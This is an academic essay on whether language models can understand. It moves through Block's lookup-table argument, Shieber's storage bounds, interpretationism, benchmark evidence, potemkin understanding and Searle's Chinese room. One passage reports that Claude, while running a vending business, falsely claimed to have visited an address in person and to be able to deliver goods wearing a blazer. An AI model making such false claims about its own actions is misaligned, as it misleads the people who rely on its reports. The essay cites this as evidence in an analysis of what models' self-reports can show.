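Block discusses a problem that helps to develop this objection. A table that the programmers finished last year contains nothing about this morning's news. Block replies that they could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for decades, since someone can be intelligent without following current events. But Crusoe can say whether it has started to rain, and a machine that receives only typed words cannot. People use words to talk about what is around them, so the machine's use of language may be defective even if every typed reply is sensible. The objection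 has less force against the robot, which has a stored response to every sequence of sights and sounds. There is nothing the robot fails to do within its time limit, so anyone who denies that it is intelligent will probably have to appeal to its processing or its origin.

How the programmers fill the table also matters. McDermott (2014), in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, argues that the example should not involve sentient beings who act out responses to every possible input. Otherwise, a great deal of thinking goes into the table, and the machine merely replays it. But if a computer program produced the entries by simulating a person's mind in detail, we would first have to decide whether the simulation could think. The example is clearest when we ignore where the table came from, which is a reason to be cautious about the intuition it produces.

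### How large the table would have to be

Take a vocabulary of 20,000 words and a conversation of 1,000 words, which lasts about five minutes at a normal speaking rate. The number of possible sequences is

20,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³⁰¹

Nearly all of these are gibberish. But even if only two words could sensibly continue the conversation at each point, which is far too few, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, conversations. The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each remark. Only the judge's words would then create new branches, so if the judge and the machine each contribute 500 words, about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ conversations would remain. A small vocabulary does not help enough either. *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay that discusses giant lookup tables, considers conversations of twenty ten-word remarks in Basic English, which has only 850 words. A table of them would need 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries.

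Shieber cites physicists' estimates that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information. A language model with a trillion 16-bit weights stores far less, about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Even if only two words could sensibly follow each word, and each conversation took up a single bit, a table of every sensible conversation would fill that storage once the conversations reached about 44 words. Current models can hold far longer conversations, so they cannot be using a complete table.

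They could still rely on a large store of shorter pieces and rules for combining them. Block suggests such a machine, with a relatively small table and a bag of tricks like ELIZA's. He notes that it would not have to be perfect, because people also misread questions, get bored and ramble. McDermott insists that the machine in the argument must have an exhaustive table rather than a vaguely imagined set of tricks. This is a fair demand, because a complete table is obviously unintelligent to most people when it only looks things up. Once we add rules that let a machine handle sentences nobody stored, we have to know what the rules are before we can say whether the machine is stupid.

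### What a conversation can establish

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible and that passing Turing's test therefore does not guarantee intelligence. But he argues that a conversation can provide extremely strong evidence that a system is not such a machine. The relevant condition is that the system can reply sensibly without a store that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. This condition concerns the system's internals, but one can test it from outside.

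He begins with the step from a sample to a general capacity, which he compares to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red region. If 75 out of 100 darts land in the red, it is unlikely that the region covers less than half of the board. Similarly, suppose a system can deal sensibly with less than half of all possible sequences of remarks, and a judge tries k sequences chosen at random. The probability that it does well on more than three-quarters of them is less than

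e^(−k/16)

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A judge who sees such a result can therefore be almost certain that the system could also have dealt with a large share of the sequences that nobody tried.

A machine cannot save storage by memorising only the remarks in the sample, because the judge's choices are not known in advance. To be ready for half of the possible remarks, it would need half of the complete table, and half of 10³⁰¹ is still too many to store. So a system that passes a long enough test is not relying on memorised conversations.

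Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a Turing test must last to rule out a memorising machine. He assumes that English carries about five bits of information per word, equivalent to 32 equally likely next words, and that people speak 200 words per minute. A memorising machine with N bits of storage could then last for at most about log₂(N) / 16.7 seconds. His later calculations also allow for the time signals take to travel through the machine, since a reply stored on the other side of the universe would take billions of years to arrive. The last row below applies the same formula to a machine with as much storage as the weights of a trillion-weight language model occupy.

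| Memorising machine | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe, with storage as dense as the smallest scale in physics allows | 37 seconds |
| The same density, but small enough for replies to arrive in time | 27 seconds |
| The same, with the stricter limit on storage that gravity is thought to impose | 18 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |
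| 1.6 × 10¹³ bits | 2.6 seconds |

Block had already replied to this kind of objection. He needs only the logical possibility of the machine, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If being intelligent were the same thing as being able to reply sensibly, nothing could reply sensibly without being intelligent, even in an imaginary world with different physics. He also speculates that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, which would let the table fit in a space the size of a human head. Shieber answers that the limit from gravity holds however finely matter divides.

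Shieber and Block can both be right, because they defend different claims. Block's argument supports the constitutive claim, that inner processing is part of what intelligence is. Shieber's argument shows that the strict evidential claim does not follow from this, since a judge can rule out the kind of processing Block objects to without examining the machine's internals.

Shieber himself says, however, that his result defeats only Block's argument and leaves open whether some other argument succeeds. The result also assumes that the judge chooses at random from all possible sequences of remarks, whereas real judges mostly ask what people usually ask, and designers can prepare for those questions. Shieber compares the problem to a rigged demonstration, in which the questioner keeps to topics that the program handles well. Someone who only reads the transcript cannot tell whether the questions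 were restricted in this way. Showing that a system has not memorised its conversations also doesn't show how it produces them.

### Dennett and the intentional stance

Block assumes there is a fact about whether a machine thinks, and that its behaviour might be misleading about it. Shieber describes two attitudes to that assumption. Some people think of intelligence as being like a cold. A child who wants to miss school can fake the symptoms without having a cold, because having one depends on a germ. Others think of intelligence as being like fluency in Italian. If someone has chatted with you in perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say they are only pretending to be fluent.

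Interpretationism develops the second attitude. It holds that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them makes the best sense of its behaviour. Its best-known defender, Daniel Dennett, distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. To predict a chess computer's moves, we could take the *physical stance* and calculate what happens in its circuits, or the *design stance* and work through its program. It is usually easier to take the *intentional stance*. We assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and predict that it will take an undefended queen. In Dennett's view, something whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail from the intentional stance has beliefs in the full sense.

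One of Dennett's examples also involves a Martian, who knows all of physics but has never heard of beliefs. A human overhears a telephone call and predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying somebody with a bottle of wine. As *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* recounts, the Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating a vast number of physical interactions, including how the car slows down at an intersection miles away to avoid a collision, so the human's success looks like magic to it.

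Critics have asked whether beliefs are then more than a convenient fiction. Stich (2011), in *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, thinks much of what Dennett says is nearly true but would remove this instrumentalism and the assumption that believers are ideally rational. *Dennett's Ark*, a review in the London Review of Books, describes Dennett as "perched precariously" between those who deny that mental states exist and those who think they are fully real.

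Dennett gives his main answer in his 1991 paper *Real Patterns*. He holds that there is a real pattern in some data if one can describe the data more briefly than by listing each item. He illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. One arrangement of five cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Someone who notices this can predict that the glider will be ten squares further along after forty steps, without working out what each cell does. The rules do not mention gliders, but the pattern is there whether or not anyone notices it. Dennett thinks beliefs are patterns of this kind in what people do.

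Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, asks why we should ever prefer explanations in terms of beliefs when chemical ones are deeper and more precise. One answer is that they group together events that chemistry treats separately. Someone who thinks the building is on fire may run, shout or telephone for help, and all of these actions make sense in light of that belief, though they involve different muscles. This is a better answer than saying that we often don't know the chemistry, which would make beliefs a stopgap.

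### Does Dennett's view let mechanism back in?

Suppose someone built Block's table, however physically implausible that is. We could predict its replies very well by assuming it believes what Aunt Bertha believes. *Real Patterns* does not obviously rule out the machine having those beliefs either, because her beliefs provide a short description of its behaviour, even though the machine itself contains an enormously long one. If having beliefs requires only that such a pattern exist in behaviour, then the machine has beliefs.

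Dennett objected to this result as the official respondent to an early version of Block's paper at a 1978 conference. He argued that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly *in a way that avoids an exponential explosion*. Block reports that Dennett said he held this view himself. Block regards the amendment as a surrender, because it makes intelligence depend partly on the process inside.

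Block also thinks the amendment fails. If a system has to avoid exponential explosion altogether, human beings may not qualify, since our brains may only postpone it for long enough to get by. If postponing it is enough, some variant of the table might qualify too. Block suggests that the amendment might also fail to exclude other unintelligent machines, such as one that works out your replies by calculating the path of every particle in your body. He adds that a robot running on a complete theory of your psychology might not really think, though Shieber reports that Block later thought this went too far.

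Block is right that Dennett's amendment makes intelligence depend partly on mechanism, at least if the amendment is part of the definition of intelligence. But it requires very little of the mechanism. Block's Martians would pass, and so would any system that uses general procedures instead of an impossibly large store. Since no real system can have a store that large, an interpretationist who accepts the amendment can still rely on behaviour in practice.

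Facts about mechanism can also give an interpretationist evidence about future behaviour. Someone who knows that a machine uses a one-hour lookup table knows that it will stop replying after an hour, even if it has sounded like Aunt Bertha until then. For the interpretationist, any beliefs the machine has still depend on its behaviour.

### Davidson's interpreter

Donald Davidson's version of interpretationism begins with someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language. Suppose the speaker, Kurt, tends to say "Es regnet" when it is raining near him. The interpreter can take this as evidence that the sentence means it is raining, but only by assuming that Kurt is usually right about the weather. Davidson holds that the interpreter has to make the same assumption about Kurt's beliefs in general, because if most of them were false, there would be no way to tell what they were about.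 He also holds that a fully informed interpreter could find out all there is to know about what Kurt means and believes.

Such an interpreter needs to see how what Kurt says connects to what is happening around him, and typed conversation leaves this out. Davidson therefore thought that Turing's test was not good enough, and Shieber lists him among its critics as someone who thinks it may be missing semantics, the connection between words and what they mean. This gives Davidson a reason to reject the typing version of Block's machine that doesn't depend on how it searches its table.

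Davidson would find the robot version harder to reject on these grounds, since its words would fit its surroundings. But he also thought that what a creature's words mean depends on its past contact with things. In a case much like Grimm's swamp book, he imagined lightning producing an exact copy of him by chance. He denied that the copy would mean anything by its words, because it had not learned them through contact with things. A table-driven robot with no such past would mean nothing by its words for the same reason. So Davidson's interpreter, unlike a judge in Turing's game, has to know the speaker's history as well as its present behaviour.

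### Starting from what the machine plainly does

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, also begin with behaviour, but they do not claim that having a mind consists in behaviour. They take it as a plain observation that if you ask ChatGPT what the capital of France is, it understands the question and answers it. They argue that one such ability is evidence for others. Something that reliably answers questions about a subject knows things about it, and something that knows things has beliefs. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, though its mind may differ from ours in many ways.

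They oppose the common practice of first choosing a theory of understanding and then checking whether a machine fits it. We can find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by asking Mandarin speakers to talk to her. We don't need a theory of what a language is, and linguists still disagree about that. Similarly, biologists could identify frogs long before they knew anything about genetics, and they needed frogs to study before they could work out what makes something a frog.

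Cappelen and Dever treat behaviour only as evidence, so Block's machine does not trouble them. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we have good reason to think he is the murderer. A philosopher who points out that an innocent person could be in that position has not weakened the case, because we already knew that. To weaken it, the philosopher would need a particular reason to think Jones is innocent. In the same way, Cappelen and Dever say, a sceptic has to identify what Block's lookup table lacks, show that nothing can think without it, and show that language models lack it too. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Block's example alone refutes the claims people make about ChatGPT.

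Cappelen and Dever go further and argue that finding a particular mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state. A speaker's brain might contain a set of grammatical rules but normally produce sentences by quick shortcuts, using the rules only to check and correct the shortcuts from time to time. Someone who examined the brain during a conversation would find the shortcuts and miss the rules, even though the speaker is in a sense following them. Cappelen and Dever add that the correction could even come from other people.

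Conversely, if researchers find a part of an image-recognition system that responds most strongly to pictures that look to us like a dog's snout, they still need a further argument to show that this part *represents* snouts. Both warnings are reasonable. But in the first example, the speaker follows the rules because of how the shortcuts were trained, so the example supports looking beyond the present mechanism to its history more than it supports relying on conversation alone.

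A more serious difficulty is whether we can reliably recognise minds. Cappelen and Dever put our reliability at well over 99% because we almost never mistake people for mindless things or refrigerators for thinking ones, but these are easy cases. They acknowledge in a note that we might be recognising people and animals by their familiar form, in which case our record would be little evidence of how well we can judge unfamiliar machines. They reply that we readily attribute minds to strange creatures in fiction, but our willingness to do so doesn't show that we would be right.

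ELIZA is a more relevant case, and they think people saw through it quickly. They cite a company vice-president who talked to it without knowing it was a program and found the exchange ridiculous after four sentences. Language models are much harder to see through. Developers have trained them on human writing and human ratings, so the models may show the usual signs of a mind whether or not they have one.

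*Three frameworks for AI mentality* raises this problem for what models say about their own mental states. Given the text they learned from, we would expect them to talk about thoughts and feelings whether or not they have any. When Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending business in its offices, the model claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Statements like these are poor evidence. Solving a problem is better evidence of understanding than claiming to be able to solve it, because a model cannot get the right answer just by sounding like someone who could.

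Cappelen and Dever describe a race between four runners in which exactly two tie. Asked how many outcomes are possible, Claude correctly answers 36, because there are six ways to choose the pair and six ways to order the resulting three places. Cappelen and Dever accept that a system could have memorised the answer, but think we should assume it reasoned unless we have evidence that it didn't. This assumption seems too generous for a well-known puzzle. An examiner can easily check by asking about five runners, for whom the answer is 240, and then about numbers of runners less likely to appear in a textbook.

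## Do tests of understanding made for people carry over to machines?

If a pupil correctly counts the possible results of a race between four runners, and then does the same for five, most teachers will conclude that the pupil understands the problem. Their confidence comes partly from the two answers and partly from what they already know about children. The more it depends on what they know about children, the less the same answers should count as evidence that a language model understands the problem.

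### What we already know about children and crows

In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published a study of OpenAI's GPT-4 and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. They gave it problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and psychology, and drew on tests that psychologists use with people and animals. They also asked for unusual combinations of subjects and styles, so that the model could not just repeat something it had memorised. When GPT-4 made a mistake in a conversation about mathematics, they judged from the rest of the conversation that it still understood the mathematics.

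Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, objects that a test can be good enough for children without being good enough for language models. Suppose a child hears a story in which someone moves cookies in a toy kitchen while a character is away, and the child has to point to where the character will look for them. If the child points to the old place, we conclude that the child understands that people can have false beliefs. We do not seriously suspect mimicry, because evolutionary biology and brain research tell us that children's brains are like adults' brains in many relevant ways. Adults pass the test by thinking, so the best explanation of the child's success is that the child is thinking too.

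Grzankowski says much the same about a crow that bends a piece of straw to get food out of a bottle. Experimenters can vary the task to see whether the crow adapts. Even if it does, it might be following a complicated but unintelligent routine, and we reject that idea partly because crow brains share important features with ours. Grzankowski calls this background support "epistemic buttressing" and thinks that language models lack it, since they run on silicon and were trained on a large part of the internet. He accepts that a machine could be intelligent in a way quite unlike ours, but thinks that showing this would require tests designed for the purpose. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) likewise lists the use of benchmarks made for people among five assumptions that researchers carry over from humans to models.

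Biology may matter less than Grzankowski suggests. The neurobiologist Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, points out that we count octopuses as intelligent because they solve new problems, even though their intelligence is spread across eight arms. Crows' intelligence depends on a part of the brain that does not correspond to our cortex. So behaviour can support an attribution of intelligence even when the inner workings are unfamiliar. But an octopus that opens a jar has not learned how from written instructions, as a language model could have. The part of Grzankowski's argument about training is stronger, because it gives a specific reason to suspect that a model might pass a test without the ability that the test measures in people.

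### How experimenters caught Clever Hans

In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic. When asked for seven times two, he tapped his hoof fourteen times. Investigators tested him with and without a crowd, with and without blinders, and with his handler or someone else present. They found that he did well only when the questioner knew the answer, because he was reacting to small movements that people made unintentionally. Many experimenters who work with animals now hide their faces to avoid giving such cues.

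The investigators of Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, thought of a rival explanation and found a situation in which it predicted a different result. They didn't have to examine his brain, but more sums from people who knew the answers would only have made him look cleverer. Grzankowski acknowledges that they succeeded by observing more behaviour. He doubts that this is enough in general, because a lookup-table machine would have a sensible reply ready in every condition. He also thinks that intelligence requires a system to process symbols *because of* what they mean, and that researchers should look inside a model to find out whether it does. Still, Hans shows that behavioural tests can expose a mimic in practice if the experimenter has a good idea of how the trick might work.

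### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

Gilestro thinks that people often refuse to count behaviour as evidence when it comes from something they have already decided cannot be intelligent. He compares this with the reception of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry. In 1772 eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her to find out whether she had written it, and they confirmed that she had. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the arguments, and that nothing in the debate about AI is comparable to the wrong done to enslaved people. He argues that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind, so he asks sceptics about AI to say in advance what measurable result would change theirs. That result must also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.

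One of his examples is a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, in which six language models and a group of non-experts judged the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85% to 97% of the time, while the people did no better than chance. The study still described the models' success as an illusion of knowledge, on the grounds that they relied on associations between words. That may be how the models did it, but the people's results deserved at least as much suspicion.

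Gilestro's charge does not apply to Grzankowski, who says he would be persuaded by evidence that a model's internal states represent things and guide its behaviour because they represent those things. A stricter standard is also not always a double standard. For example, a teacher who suspects that one pupil saw the exam paper beforehand can reasonably give that pupil extra questions.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers often worry about undeserved success in language models but forget about undeserved failure. With people, we accept that both happen, since one student may cheat and another may know the material but fail because of nerves. With a language model, for example, researchers can test grammar by asking which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or by checking which one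 the model gives a higher probability. Hu and Frank found that models often did better on the second measure. The first also requires a model to answer questions about grammar, which is a separate skill.

Comparisons between people and models can also mislead when the two are tested under different conditions. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The amount of processing a model does before answering can also affect the result. In one example, someone putting glow sticks into jars has to buy larger jars because something is too big. Asked what was too big, an experimental model favoured "jars" after a few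 steps of internal processing and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) connects such cases with what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation, the habit of judging animals or machines against an inflated picture of human ability. We might expect a model to get nearly every sentence right before crediting it with grammar, while excusing people's mistakes as slips. Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to learn why a model failed is to look inside it, and that what we find there can strengthen the case for a machine's understanding as well as weaken it.

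### How much should one test result count?

An invented example helps to make these disagreements more precise. Suppose that a system must be either an understander or a mimic, and that both pass familiar test items 90% of the time. A pass on a familiar item is then equally likely either way and tells us nothing. On altered items, which differ from anything in the textbooks, the understander still passes 90% of the time but the mimic only 30%. Bayes' rule tells us to multiply the odds we started with by the ratio of these two figures:

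new odds = old odds × (0.9 / 0.3) = old odds × 3

Five passes multiply the odds in favour of the understander by 3⁵, or 243. Someone who began with even odds should then favour the understander by 243 to 1, while someone who began by thinking a mimic 1,000 times more likely should still favour the mimic by about 4 to 1. A failure shifts the odds more than a pass does, because the mimic fails 70% of the time and the understander only 10%, so each failure divides the odds by seven.

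Grzankowski argues partly from the odds of understanding that we start with, which he takes to be already high for a child and much lower for a model, because it doesn't share our biology. Gilestro also wants to set the starting odds using what we know about a system's design, training and internals, but openly and by the same rules for everyone. He asks us to imagine finding one of today's language models in an alien space probe, with no record of how it was made. He suspects that many people would then think it more likely to be intelligent than they do now, though he accepts that how something was made is evidence.

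The figure of 243 assumes that the five results are independent, meaning that once we know which kind of system we have, its result on one item tells us nothing about the next. Leaked items break this assumption. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the whole test was in the training data, in which case the mimic passes each item 90% of the time. The probability that a mimic passes all five is then

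0.9 × 0.3⁵ + 0.1 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.061

An understander passes all five items with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the odds of understanding grow by a factor of only 9.6. Using a hundred items would barely raise that factor, which can never exceed 10, because a mimic that has seen the test will do as well as an understander however long the test is.

A surface cue that all the items share, such as the right answer always being the longest, causes the same kind of problem. If the mimic has a 30% chance of noticing the cue, and gets every item right when it does, five passes favour the understander by only about 2 to 1. An examiner would learn more from two very different items than from five that share a cue.

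The example also shows why undeserved failures matter. Suppose the altered items require counting, and the system that understands is bad at counting and passes only 40% of them. A pass now multiplies the odds of understanding by 4/3, and a failure multiplies them by 6/7. The test is then nearly useless, although the machine's scores might still look low enough to conclude confidently that it doesn't understand.

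### Can a model use what it can define?

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask why a short exam tells us so much about people. Their answer is that people misunderstand things in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding that people actually have. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. Let f be a way of sorting examples into correct and incorrect, f* the right way, and F_h the set of ways that occur among people. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

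if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A keystone is a set of questions that people can answer correctly only if they understand a concept. Language models may misunderstand concepts in ways that no person does, and if so, their correct answers to a keystone don't show that they understand. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of that name, for cases where a model answers the keystone correctly but misunderstands the concept.

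"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. It treated a correct definition as the answer that would show understanding in a person, and the models gave one 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that required them to produce or edit an example of it. They also misjudged whether something was an example a little over a quarter of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its own words did not rhyme.

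This is good evidence that a correct definition tells us less about a model's understanding than about a person's. It is weaker evidence that the models' mistakes were ones no person would make. Mancoridis and colleagues support that claim with examples, not results from a matched group of people, and plenty of people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet could not write one. Their consistency test avoids this problem. They asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked it to classify what it had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. So some newer models had largely overcome this failure by the time the study came out. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on another measure, in which each model wrote new questions, answered them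 and graded its own answers.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tried a similar design on newer models. They used ARC, a set of puzzles in which one sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of these puzzles, and two other models solved 63% and 73%. Beger and colleagues then asked for five other uses of each rule:

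- writing a program that carries it out
- telling correct pairs of grids from incorrect ones
- inventing a new pair
- repairing a faulty pair
- working backwards from the second grid to the first

The five models managed all five uses on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that Beger and colleagues wrote, the figure was 1% to 8%.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, since even the understander in the invented example would get all five right only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore also report the score expected if a model's five results were independent. They ran most of the models with little time to reason. They also kept a new puzzle if at least one of the two or three colleagues who tried it found the right grid, so they do not know how often people would manage all five uses. More worryingly, models often contradicted a rule they had written down correctly. GPT-5.4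 was also inconsistent between runs, completing 185 puzzles in one and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

### Altering familiar problems

If ABC changes to ABE, what should MNO change to? The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles like this. Lewis and Mitchell then asked similar questions using an alphabet with the letters in a different order. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

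Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require a solver to count positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models could not do reliably without a tool, such as one that runs code. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the printed alphabet. Millière and Rathkopf explain that the same demand may therefore cause much more trouble for a model than for a person. An examiner can check this by testing counting separately. If a model cannot find the letter two places after M in the new alphabet, its failure on the puzzle is little evidence about whether it can reason by analogy.

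Later tests show both progress and remaining gaps. In *A2RBench* (2026), fifteen people with different technical backgrounds and no time limit did considerably better than Gemini 3 Pro on 108 abstract puzzles, some of which repeated an earlier puzzle with new symbols. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) finds that models trained to reason step by step are more robust on tests about what other people think. It also explains that it is hard to tell whether the reasoning itself is responsible, because researchers cannot switch it off in some models and companies often show only a summary of it.

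Even rewording a question can change a model's answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gave models several paraphrases of each question in well-known benchmarks. On average, a model's answer changed across paraphrases for 15% to 30% of the questions. A drop in scores on an entirely new test is harder to explain. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) finds that models have scored above 80% on most older benchmarks and that nearly all the unsolved ones are recent. The new tests may be more difficult, or the old ones may have leaked into the training data. Altering an old item without making it harder helps to distinguish these explanations.

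### Easy questions that models still get wrong

In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test of 544 questions that most people find easy, written in groups of four closely related questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models from earlier that year had got wrong at least once in four attempts, so the test makes models look worse on easy questions than they generally are.

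The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. When a model had to be right across repeated attempts and all the related questions, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. Some drop is expected, because a system that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions in a row right only 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Models now have much less trouble with simple text tasks than early models, which often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", partly because they received the word as a few tokens and not as separate letters.

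Other tests from the same month also suggest that vision problems cause many failures. *TuringSpace* (2026) gave models interactive puzzles about objects in space. Misreading the image caused 57.1% of the failures, and more than half even on tasks that require mentally rotating, folding or cutting an object. GPT-6 Astra failed less often than Gemini 4 Argon mainly because it misread fewer images. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), models scored between 4.6% and 27.5% on counting. Eight models all failed the same 461 of 2,876 questions in each of three runs, so these failures were not random.

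Whether such failures count against understanding depends on what the system is supposed to understand. A short-sighted student who misreads a diagram may still understand geometry, and an examiner can find out by describing the diagram in words. But a household robot's ability to judge how far away the table is matters to whether it understands the room.

### When a model has read how understanding sounds

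People usually have to understand a subject before they can write well about it, but a language model may produce definitions, worked solutions and thoughtful expressions of doubt because such passages usually come next in texts on that subject. The results on potemkin understanding fit the idea that this sometimes happens, since definitions are common in writing and the models were much better at stating them than at applying them.

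The training text also contains the tests themselves. Textbooks describe the false-belief test, give the right answer and explain it. A small child has read none of them, so the same answer is better evidence of understanding in a child. Mancoridis and colleagues addressed this problem for some of their literary examples by using entries from poetry competitions held after each model's training data ended, so that the models would not have seen them.

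Gilestro replies that people learn from other people's words too, and that nobody dismisses a mathematician's proof because the mathematician once studied similar problems. He accepts the worry about leaked answers when someone raises it about a particular test and says how to check, but rejects it as an excuse for ignoring every result. This seems right, and mathematics offers especially good checks. Kelly and colleagues mention that AI has helped make progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with results that a computer has checked step by step. The training text could not have contained a result that nobody had yet proved, and fluent writing does not help a proof pass the check.

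Hills's account of understanding relies on explanations of things like why a friend is upset or why it is wrong to eat meat. An examiner usually has to judge these explanations by how convincing they are, and a model could have learned to imitate convincing explanations. Woodward's "what if?" questions are safer when the examiner can find out the answer independently. For example, if a model predicts what will happen when a particular part is removed from an unfamiliar machine, the examiner can remove the part to check the prediction, however persuasive it sounds.

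## Does the way language models are built and trained rule out understanding?

Critics who worry about leaked answers might be persuaded by a better test, but others think no test could help, because what language models are, or how they learn, makes understanding impossible for them. If one of their arguments is sound, we can rule out understanding without examining what a particular model has learned. The most famous of these arguments is about computer programs in general and predates language models by decades.

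### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. A program could work out the unstated fact that he did not eat the hamburger, because the programmers had supplied information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers said that such programs literally understood the stories.

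In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English and a large supply of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. People outside send in more Chinese characters, and he uses the rules, which identify characters only by their shapes, to choose which ones to send back. He does not know that the characters coming in are stories and questions, or that the ones he sends out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer running a program does, and he does not understand any of the Chinese.

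The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the reasoning roughly like this:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Block's argument about the lookup-table machine rules out understanding for only some kinds of processing. Searle's rules it out for all programs, however sophisticated, because he thinks a program responds only to the form of symbols and form alone is never enough for meaning. David Chalmers parodies this argument by noting that a recipe is also purely formal, and nothing purely formal is crumbly, but following a recipe can still produce a crumbly cake. Likewise, a program on paper understands nothing, but a computer running it is a physical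 system with effects of its own.

Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes. The whole system may understand Chinese even if he does not, just as an English speaker understands English although no single neuron in their brain does. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the entire system but still not understand Chinese.

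Block and David Cole think this would be more like having two minds in one head. Cole points out that if someone asked Searle in Chinese how tall he was or what he had for breakfast, the reply would not express his beliefs. Searle finds the idea of a second mind absurd. He says the only reason to believe in it is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He is right that his critics have not shown that the system understands. But he set out to show that it does not, and his own ignorance of Chinese proves this only if nothing else in his head could understand the language.

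Our intuitions about a system of this size are also hard to trust. Searle would need about a trillion multiplications to produce one token by hand from a model that uses a trillion weights. At one multiplication per second, that would take him about 32,000 years. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare his argument to that of someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce such waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see them.

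A different reply is that the program in the room understands nothing but could if it controlled a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle answers that the camera would only send him more symbols. He would not know that they came from a camera, or that the symbols he sent out were moving the robot's arms. Jerry Fodor objected that a man shuffling symbols may be the wrong kind of link between a camera and a robot's thoughts, and that Searle's example does not show that every link would be wrong. Searle also points out that anyone who gives this reply concedes that understanding depends on connections to the world as well as on a program. This is true, but a machine can have such connections, so the concession does not rule out understanding in machines.

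### Would it help to look inside the room?

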